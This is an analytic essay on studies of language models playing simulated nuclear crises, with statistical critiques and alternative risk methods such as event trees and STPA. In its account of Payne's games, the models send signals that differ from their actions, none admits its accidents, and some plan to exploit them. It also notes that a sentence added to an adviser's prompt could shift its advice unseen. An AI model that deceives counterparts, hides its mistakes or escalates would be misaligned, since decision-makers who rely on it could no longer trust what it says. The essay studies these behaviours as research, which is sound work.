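A lead of five points of territory won the game outright. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither could wait to see the other's move. The one exception in the scoring, which matters for the 95% figure, was that a strategic threat (850 or 950) counted for no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat (350) unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon.

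The signals were meant to reveal deception. On the lower rungs, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 on the ladder, its actions went beyond them 70% of the time. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls the models "very savvy" at saying one thing and doing another.

I find this evidence weaker than the evidence of escalation. One passage in Payne's appendix describes the signal as a way to communicate within a turn, but another says the opponent saw it only on the next turn, together with the action. If the second is right, a signal could build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't deceive the opponent about the move it accompanied.

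### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The wins in the table exclude games a model played against itself. The average action is measured in points on Payne's ladder.

| | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
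|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much under a deadline. Claude played almost the same way with or without one, and its results declined mostly because it lost all three deadline games to GPT-5.2, after winning all three without a deadline.

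The win rates are uncertain because there were so few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against the other models. If deadlines made no difference, it would still win all or lose all of its four open-ended games about 6% of the time by chance. The evidence that deadlines changed its moves is much stronger. Counting both sides of its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached rung 450 or higher in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A split this uneven would occur by chance in well under 1% of cases.

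It is harder to tell whether the deadline was the cause, because the deadline scenarios were also more desperate. In one, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would end their government and that they had to consider all options. None of the 21 games used these scenarios without a deadline, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. This suggests that the deadline was the cause, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

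Payne argues that training on human ratings, which rewards answers people judge helpful and harmless, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it. He can't check this from outside OpenAI, but it fits a game in which GPT-5.2's regime would fall if it lost. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had just predicted a conventional mobilisation, based on GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced.

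Gemini made the same error as an analyst who concludes that an opportunist is harmless because he has been quiet for ten years. If B tested an adviser like GPT-5.2 only on slow-moving crises, the model's advice could surprise B's own admiral just as much when an ultimatum was about to expire.

### Threats and concessions

Threats rarely made an opponent de-escalate. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the opponent took a less severe action on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude only 34, with nearly the same success rate. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the rate is 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. In the blog post *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) attributes the 25% to tactical nuclear use, but in his paper that figure covers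 all nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements.

These percentages show that opponents seldom de-escalated, but the threats may still have worked by preventing escalation. If B planned to land troops and A's threat persuaded it not to, Payne's method would count B as not having de-escalated. The percentages also need to be compared with turns on which nobody made a threat. If opponents de-escalated on 10% of those turns, a rate of 27% would mean that threats helped.

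The finding on concessions is clearer. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, scored below zero and ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Losing models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never offered the other side anything. The mildest action the models took was Return to Start Line, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Payne doesn't count this as accommodation or withdrawal, but a real government might well call it a withdrawal, since it returns all soldiers to their positions before the crisis.

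Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because they learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, which is full of threats and resolve and has much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. The game's scoring is a simpler possible explanation, because a side that chose a lower rung on the escalation ladder than its opponent lost territory, and territory decided the game.

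Payne had no human players, so his results can't show whether people would have conceded more under the same rules.

### Accidents that looked like attacks

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Models that had accidents were prompted to consider telling their opponents, but none did so explicitly. Some instead planned to exploit the mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might convince Claude that GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

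The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having "a consistent escalation bias". B would face the same problem after an intrusion by A's software, but B could at least ask for logs. In Payne's game, a model could only claim that an escalation was accidental, with no way to prove it. Admitting an accident also had little benefit, because looking reckless could be useful. Still, the models' silence about their accidents suggests that a hotline may not clear up real ones. If A's leaders relied on a model like these to draft their messages, it might advise them not to mention that the shot was a mistake.

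The accident rule also affects the results. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only push actions upwards and that Payne's totals include them as if the models had chosen them. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725, and the program raised both to 1000.

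The objection is sound. Payne discloses the facts behind it but doesn't always take them into account. He presents GPT-5.2's turn 19 move as a surprise attack that exploited its reputation, with a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000. But GPT-5.2 both announced and chose 725, and the accident raised the action to 1000.

### What the 95% counts

Press reports disagree on whether the 95% figure that made Payne's study famous refers to nuclear signalling or nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling in the headline, but then quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Axios reports that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, although Payne's figure for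 that is 100%.

The confusion starts in Payne's paper, which gives 95% for two different things. Both amount to 20 of the 21 games.

| What happened | Games | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side reached 125 | 21 (100%) | Any nuclear announcement, threat or use |
| Both sides reached 125 | 20 (95%) | The same, by each side |
| At least one side reached 450 | 20 (95%) | Nuclear use, but also the threats at 850 and 950 |
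| At least one side reached 850 | 16 (76%) | Mostly threats against cities |

The count of games in which both sides reached 125 holds up. According to Payne's results for each model, every player reached 125 in every game except GPT-5.2 in one game, so both sides signalled in all but one game. That game appears to be GPT-5.2's match against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going above 125. If so, it is also the only game in which nobody reached 450, which explains why the two figures are equal.

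The claim about tactical use may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. Payne labels everything from 450 upwards as the actual use of tactical weapons, but a state at 850 or 950 has only made a threat. He mentions three occasions on which a state threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If there were no others, nuclear weapons were used in between 17 and 20 games (81% to 95%). The lower figure assumes that the three threats came from different games in which nobody ever used a nuclear weapon, and the higher figure assumes that someone later used one in every game where such a threat was made.

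Even that range includes accidents, because the program could turn a model's choice of a nuclear threat (350) into a strike. Payne's paper doesn't give the number of games in which a model deliberately chose to use a nuclear weapon, but someone could count them from the full results he has published.

The figure is also a share of games, so a 40-turn game counts in full if either side crosses the line once. The share of moves is far lower. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model was at 450 or above in at most 11% of its moves. The share of moves describes how a model usually behaves, but the share of games matters more for nuclear weapons because a single use can be catastrophic.

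Both sides made nuclear threats or went further in 95% of the games, and at least one nuclear weapon went off in most games.

### Newer models

Nuclear use was rare in the study by Rivera and colleagues and common in Payne's, but the games were too different to show that models became more warlike in two years. The first game had eight nations and sometimes began in peace, while Payne's put two nuclear powers into a crisis and rewarded the side that escalated further. Measuring a trend would require running the same game on old and new models.

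Payne expected the three models he tested to be superseded soon, and their developers have since released newer ones. He wrote in February 2026 that some follow-up work was under way, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of his game with the newer models. His results are therefore weak evidence about any system B might buy today, especially since his three models differed so much from one another despite being from the same period.

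Cost is unlikely to stop B's navy from running similar games. Payne has released his code, and the essay critical of his work estimates that all 21 games cost less than $30 in model fees. Even if a newer model cost ten times as much to run, the navy could play several hundred games against it, with and without a deadline, for less than $15 each.

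## What makes the results of these simulations change?

Payne's models threatened or used nuclear weapons in almost every game, but other researchers found that similar models in simulated crises mostly looked for a way out of the crisis. A's analyst needs to know why the results differ, because B's adviser will have a different goal, prompt and wording from any researcher's.

### A goal to win

The models may have escalated because their instructions were to win. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, ran three versions of the game.

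1. The players set their own agendas. They avoided war, though they staged what League and Dawson call non-operational nuclear demonstrations.
2. Red received some new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Suppose they had run the second and third versions three times each, and nuclear weapons were used in all three games with the goal and none without it. Even if the goal made no difference, the three nuclear games would all be the ones with the goal one time in 20. The third version also changed two things at once, because it gave Red a set goal and made that goal ambitious. A goal of finding terms that both sides could accept might have had the opposite effect.

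The comparison with Payne is even weaker because his models chose from a menu of 30 options, while League and Dawson's models wrote their moves freely. The menu might explain part of the difference in results, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they don't know which change mattered.

They argue that, if they are right about goals, the earlier studies measured the "harness" (the rules and software around the model) more than the model itself. That would reassure A only slightly, because a navy that buys an AI adviser also builds a harness for it, and an admiral in a territorial dispute is quite likely to ask for a settlement on his own terms. The danger would then lie mostly in the objective he gives it, which A's analyst can't see.

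### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. Their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark has 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model recommends one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers put different states into the same scenarios and added sentences to some of them, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

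The nuclear-option rate, the share of escalation answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both are Chinese models, so the developer's country doesn't explain the gap. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

A low rate of nuclear use per decision can produce a much higher rate per game. If a player chose nuclear use with a probability of 2% on each of 20 turns, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 33% of games (1 − 0.98²⁰). With two such players, at least one would do so in 55% of games. This accumulation probably can't explain the results of GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies. It reached rung 450 or higher in all eight of its appearances in Payne's deadline games, although that count includes threats against cities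 as well as nuclear use. Something about the game must have led it to escalate.

Models in the benchmark often gave different answers to the same prompt, which is its most awkward result for anyone buying an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

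The researchers shuffled the order of the options for every run, so some of the disagreement could come from the order. The effect was probably small, because models chose each of the five positions 17% to 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position didn't matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that models' free-form decisions also change when a crisis prompt is reworded or run again.

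A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Restraint in one area also doesn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A navy that tested an AI adviser only in crises would learn little about how it would handle a proposal to limit patrols.

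### Which state the model advises

Changing the name of the state made a larger difference than most other changes. With the rest of the scenario unchanged, the models recommended nuclear options an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models recommended them most often for North Korea, while Claude did so more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

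Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the pattern may not be stable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that in an earlier benchmark, also led by Jensen, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. That benchmark used different models and questions, and either difference could explain the reversal.

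This matters if A's analyst uses a model to predict what B will do. She can keep the fleet, islet and incident the same, change only B's name, and run the model again. If the forecast changes, some of it came from what the model had learned about B. That could be useful knowledge of B's doctrine or a stereotype, and only someone who knows B can tell which.

The language a model reasons in can also change the results. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If A's analyst tests a copy of B's adviser in English but B's officers use another language, her results may not apply.

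### Pressure and missing options

The benchmark also tested pressure by adding two sentences to the prompt, one stating that the situation endangered the state's survival and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence referred to a strategic strike, the nuclear-option rate rose significantly for only three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. When it referred to a tactical strike, only DeepSeek changed significantly. These effects are modest, given that the prompts themselves raised the nuclear option. The two sentences always appeared together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

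A fixed list of options might force models into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. To check this, the researchers reran one prompt from each of a random tenth of the scenarios with "None of the above" as an added option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. The two experts then compared the models' 40 proposed alternatives with the original options. In 28 cases, at least one expert matched the alternative to that model's most common earlier answer. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

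The menu therefore seems to distort escalation answers somewhat, though not enough to explain most of the nuclear threats. It causes more trouble on arms control, where models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14. A menu with only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves out most of what diplomats do. The check also can't replace a game with free-form moves, because a model that has just read five options may propose something close to them.

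### Instructions that calm a model

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game ten times for each change, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. One change was to the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always chooses its most likely next word. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Scores for actions ranged from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

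| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

These are large effects for such small changes, but the games still escalated. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it. Nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per nation per run to zero. With eight nations and ten runs, 0.08 is only about six nuclear actions, which could all have happened in one or two runs.

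Lowering the temperature may also work less well on other models. If an adviser recommends restraint in four runs out of five and a nuclear threat in the other, a low temperature would remove most of the threats. But if it recommends the threat in three runs out of five, a low temperature would make it do so nearly every time. In the benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones, which suggests that it is often closer to the first case.

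The escalation score also ignores whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. An adviser that gave up the islet at the first protest would score very well. But an adviser that always seeks calm would do badly against an opponent that seizes territory, as delayed return of fire does in A's loss table.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs per change on one small model are not enough to support that conclusion. They reply that Mistral-7B was a hard test, because it has had less training to avoid harmful output than the models Rivera and colleagues used. That is a fair point about the model's tendency to escalate. But if 50 words can make a model less likely to escalate, another 50 could make it more likely to, as the goal League and Dawson gave Red may have done. A threat model should therefore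 list the prompt as an asset. A provoker with access to B's prompts could change B's advice with one sentence, and a log that recorded only the advice would not reveal the change.

Some instructions have little effect. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with national-security experts, found that models responded to the orders they received but not to the backgrounds of the people they were playing. League and Dawson count being able to specify a player's background as an advantage of AI players, but if newer models have the same limitation, A's analyst could ask one to play B's cautious president and then B's ambitious admiral, and get much the same behaviour from both.

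### Gains and losses

Psychologists have long known that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, a pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained with prospect theory. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models do the same. In the military scenarios, a model chose between three options:

- negotiate, for a certain 0.5 points of territory
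- match the other side's move, for a 50% chance of 1 point
- escalate, for a 25% chance of 2 points.

Each is worth 0.5 points on average. Half the prompts described the points as gains, and the other half as losses prevented. Five versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered each prompt 25 times.

In the three English scenarios, the models chose to escalate in one of more than 700 valid decisions. The framing affected how often they chose the middle option.

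| Scenario | Chose to match when facing a loss | Chose to match when facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | 75% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |

Payne suggests that the language of diplomacy leads models to act like responsible statesmen. In a sports scenario with the same structure, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind. When he presented the choices to two of the models as pure mathematics, both identified that the options were equal and the framing made no difference.

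Models avoided escalation less consistently in French. They chose to escalate in 12 of about 245 answers to a French version of the border dispute, and in none of 240 answers to the English version. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times if all the answers were independent, but they weren't fully independent because the same few models gave all of them.

If A and B each answer every extra boat with one of their own, the buildup never settles, even though matching sounds moderate. Both sides may also believe they are losing, since each thinks it already owns the islet. If each side's adviser recommended matching 75% of the time, both would recommend it in 56% of such crises, compared with about 21% if both treated the islet as a possible gain. This assumes the two advisers decide independently, but two copies of one model might agree more often.

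The study is less informative about nuclear crises. Each model made a single decision with no opponent to respond, and escalation never scored higher than negotiation, whereas Payne's later tournament rewarded escalation. Claude Sonnet 4, which was in both studies, chose to escalate at most once in the English scenarios here but averaged 187 or more on the tournament's escalation ladder, well above the level for all-out conventional war. The studies differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, but it is good evidence that a model has no fixed level of aggression across crises.

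### Training text or the rules of the game?

The sharpest disagreement about causes is between two essays in War on the Rocks. Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to training text, while League and Dawson reply that it may depend on the goals set in a game.

Some of League and Dawson's own evidence supports Panda and Reddie. In a set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have recited history instead of reasoning about the situation. An AI adviser might likewise repeat the history of the Cuban Missile Crisis when faced with a dispute over a strait that resembles it.

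Training text can't fully explain the results, though, because a model's behaviour changes from one game to another while its training stays the same. Mistral-7B also de-escalated much more when told to consider de-escalation, so its training text must have contained enough about restraint for it to follow the instruction. Goals can't fully explain the results either, since ERNIE and GLM were given the same questions and differed by 15 points. Later stages of training may account for part of that difference. Elbaum and Panter note that GPT-4-Base, which lacked such training, escalated most in Rivera and colleagues' study.

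League and Dawson propose running one fixed model version through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. This would separate the effects of the two differences between their game and Payne's. But it couldn't rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation, because every run would use a model trained on the same text. A goal to win might lead to nuclear use because that text so often connects winning with threats.

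A better test would vary the training text too. Researchers could take two copies of an open model and train one further on accounts of negotiated settlements and accepted defeats, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. Each copy would play with no set goal, with the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and with the goal of settling it on terms both sides accept. Under each of these conditions, it would play some games with free-form moves and others with a menu of moves. That makes 12 combinations, or 480 games at 40 games each. People who don't know which combination produced a game would place every move on the same escalation ladder.

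| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Nuclear use rises with the goal to win, equally in both copies | Goals |
| Nuclear use is lower in the copy trained on settlements, whatever the goal | Training text |
| Nuclear use is higher with the menu, whatever the goal | Format of the moves |
| The goal to win raises nuclear use much less in the copy trained on settlements | Goals and training text together |

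With nuclear use in about 30% of games, 160 games for each goal would usually be enough to detect a 15-percentage-point difference between two goals. The last row compares two differences, so the effect there would have to be about 30 points to be detected as reliably. Detecting a 15-point effect there would take four times as many games.

A negative result for training text would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because the added text would be tiny compared with the model's existing training data. The experiment would also need human players as a comparison. If people told to win on their own terms also used nuclear weapons in most games, the instruction would be at fault, and replacing the AI adviser with a human officer would not fix the problem.

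Until someone runs such a test, the evidence points more to the game than to the text as the cause, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each behaved so differently in different settings. The evidence doesn't show which feature of the game was responsible.

### What an operator would have to prove

In other fields where failures can kill, an operator may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This puts the burden of proof on the operator.

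A's navy might test the claim that its adviser, with a given model version, prompt and set of documents, will not recommend firing first when a vessel loses its sensors. "Our adviser is cautious" would be too vague to test. A would have to use the goals its admirals would set, in the language they use, and ask the question many times under a deadline. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend testing each finished system separately, since prompts, documents and tools may change how a model behaves.

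*Human vs. Machine* argued in 2024 that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of leading language models, because mathematical proofs worked only on smaller, specialised systems. If that is still true, a safety case has to rest on tests, which leave some risk. If an adviser makes no dangerous recommendation in 300 independent runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/300, or 1%. A fleet that consulted it 1,000 times a year could still expect up to ten dangerous recommendations.

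The 1% also applies only to situations like the ones tested. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. A supplier's update can change the model after the tests, so A would need to keep the tested version or repeat the tests.

These results would make it hard to write a convincing safety case for an AI adviser on nuclear threats. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one run and rejects it in the next, that inconsistency is enough to fail it, regardless of whether either answer is wise.

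### Finding failures without forecasting wars

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that these studies give AI a role it does not and will not have, because people will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also points out that no training data exist on how to fight a nuclear war. The first objection is a good reason not to treat a model's nuclear launch in a game as a forecast. The objection is weaker when applied to a model's advice, which can reach the person who decides.

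To turn the results into a probability of war, A's analyst would need at least four figures: the chance of a serious crisis, the chance that B's leader consults a model in it, the chance that the model recommends force, and the chance that the leader follows the recommendation. The simulations bear only on the third. Even on the benchmark's own questions, the average for nuclear options ranged from 8% to 23% across models and from 10% to 31% across states. The benchmark's scenarios are also not a random sample of the crises that B might face. Multiplying one of these figures by guesses for the other three would produce a probability with no real support.

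The simulations are much better at finding failure modes, the specific ways an adviser can go wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that a rigorous understanding of these is needed to determine which military uses, if any, suit language models. A single run can reveal that a failure is possible, but it takes many runs to show how common it is. The analyst could vary the goal, the deadline, B's name and the language one at a time, and record which changes reverse the advice.

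She could also use a model to suggest attacks or motives missing from her list of adversary types. Panda and Reddie similarly favour using models to help human players think through an opponent's likely responses. A bad suggestion does little harm in this role, because people check it before it affects the fleet.

Suppose one simulation run produces an adviser that treats forty minutes of jamming as the start of a landing and recommends opening fire. A could then require an officer to check the original sensor record before acting on such advice. This would take a few minutes, and A could justify it without knowing whether the bad advice appears once in 20 runs or once in 500.

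## How else can escalation risk be assessed?

Wargames played by language models test only one step in the escalation to war, the machine's advice. Analysts can study the other steps with probability trees, hazard analysis that doesn't need probabilities, experiments with people, and reviews of near misses.

### Following a false alarm forward

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along the path that concerns her. Suppose A and B each have 20 false alarms a year, in which sensors wrongly indicate an attack. All the figures in the table are invented.

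| Step | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year, for each operator | 20 | 20 |
| The machine recommends an alert | 5% | 5% |
| The commander accepts the recommendation | 10% | 40% |
| The rival responds to the alert | 20% | 60% |
| Nobody halts the response in time | 10% | 30% |
| Expected escalations a year, for each operator | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| Expected escalations a year, for both together | 0.004 | 0.144 |

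The rate rises from one escalation every 250 years in peacetime to one about every seven years in a crisis. This is a 36-fold increase, although no single step becomes more than four times as likely (4 × 3 × 3 = 36).

Peacetime tests therefore underestimate the risk in a crisis. A's navy could run drills in calm years, measure every step correctly and arrive at 0.004. It could not derive the figures in the crisis column from that data, because commanders are more likely to believe an alarm, and rivals more likely to respond, when they expect an attack.

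A navy that has data from both conditions can still underestimate the risk. Suppose a crisis fills one month of every year. The true rate is about 0.016 a year, and three-quarters of it comes from that month. An analyst who averages each step over the whole year gets 12.5% for acceptance, 23% for a response and 12% for a failure to halt. Using these averages, she calculates a rate of about 0.007 a year, less than half the true rate, even though every average is correct. Her calculation treats the steps as independent, but the commander is most likely to accept an alert in the same month that the rival is most likely to respond.

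The steps can also depend on each other, because people check a machine less when it is reliable. Better software might produce fewer false alarms, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that automation has made nuclear power plants and airliners safer. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If new software halved A's and B's false alarms but raised acceptance from 10% to 25%, the peacetime rate would rise from 0.004 to 0.005.

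### Working back from a nuclear launch

A fault tree works back from a disaster to its possible causes. It resembles Schneier's attack tree, with probabilities in place of costs. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND node and adds them at an OR node. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built such a tree for the United States and Russia. The event at the top is a launch by either country in the mistaken belief that it is under attack. Underneath are the stages through which the US warning system passes an alarm:

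1. One type of sensor indicates a possible attack. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. A second type of sensor seems to confirm it. This happened twice a year in three of those seven years and never in the other four.
3. The president hears of the attack and decides whether to launch. No false alarm is known to have reached this stage in the United States.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's system works in roughly the same way and that, in a crisis, leaders might hear of a first-stage alarm that nobody had resolved in time. They gave each uncertain input a range of values, drew 10,000 combinations and calculated the yearly probability of a mistaken launch for each.

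| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Roughly half of the mean risk comes from crises, even though the inputs imply that the two countries spend only about 14 hours of an average year in crisis.

The ranges are so wide partly because there is almost no data for some inputs. No leader has launched after a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one who explicitly considered it, in 1995, when Russian warning systems flagged a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile. They estimate such probabilities by first treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updating on the record. After a single case without a launch, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three, which mostly reflects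 the starting assumption.

History can't narrow the ranges much either. The model covers 37 years without a mistaken launch, which lets Barrett and colleagues reject a yearly probability above 8% with 95% confidence. But 37 years without a mistaken launch would occur 47% of the time if the yearly probability were 2%, and 99% of the time if it were 0.02%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower probability.

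Comparisons between policies are more reliable, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both of the estimates being compared. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Keeping both countries' forces at a lower alert level half of the time would instead cut it to 0.5%. Barrett and colleagues caution against adopting these measures before checking how they affect the risk of deliberate war.

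Barrett and colleagues' tree includes one kind of hostile actor, terrorists whose nuclear attack resembles a strike by the other country. In the version where leaders launch only during crises, terrorism causes fewer than one serious false alarm per million years. This is because, in the model, a terrorist attack coincides with a crisis only by chance. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that terrorists might deliberately attack during a crisis.

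State C could certainly forge an alarm. Suppose it waits for a crisis in the strait, and its forgery is good enough to make A's machine recommend an alert half of the time. With the crisis figures above, one forgery has a 3.6% chance of causing an escalation (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3), which equals the risk from nine peaceful years of ordinary false alarms. The event tree can't supply the probability that C would try this, but adversarial risk analysis could.

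### Looking for unsafe orders

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding accidents that inadequate control of a system could cause, even if no part breaks. Applying it to A's fleet takes four steps.

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, the conditions that could lead to them. One loss is a war with B. One hazard is that a vessel fires on a boat that isn't attacking.
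2. She draws the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. A's ministry sets rules for the admiral, the admiral chooses a mode for the fleet software, and the software commands the vessels. Sensor reports travel back up.
3. She takes each order and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One unsafe control action in the strait is that the fleet software permits a vessel to return fire while its sensors are jammed and no officer has confirmed an attack.
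4. She works out how that could happen. The software might count the loss of a signal as an attack, jamming might block an officer's order to hold fire, or the admiral's display might wrongly show the vessel in its delayed mode.

The analyst can then write a rule requiring a vessel that loses its sensors to hold fire until an officer confirms an attack. She can also turn the unsafe control action into a test for the operator's safety case.

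An American example suggests that the danger is realistic. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who reported that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, worried about saboteurs disabling its sensors. In a nuclear crisis, it would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues could include this danger in their fault tree because Blair had documented it. An analyst using STPA could find it without a precedent, because she has to ask what each person or machine will infer from a missing report.

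STPA also suits hazards that no single failure explains, such as the buildup in which A's and B's fleets each followed their own rules. A diagram of both fleets would show that they have no common authority, though A would have to guess much of B's half.

The method produces a list of dangers without probabilities. A one-in-20 danger and a one-in-a-million danger each get a line, and someone still has to decide which to fix first. The list can also include a broken sensor and a jammer as two causes of the same unsafe order, with no account of why anyone would use the jammer.

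### How people treat a machine's advice

Researchers can measure part of the commander's step in the event tree. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The suggestion was randomly right or wrong.

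People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

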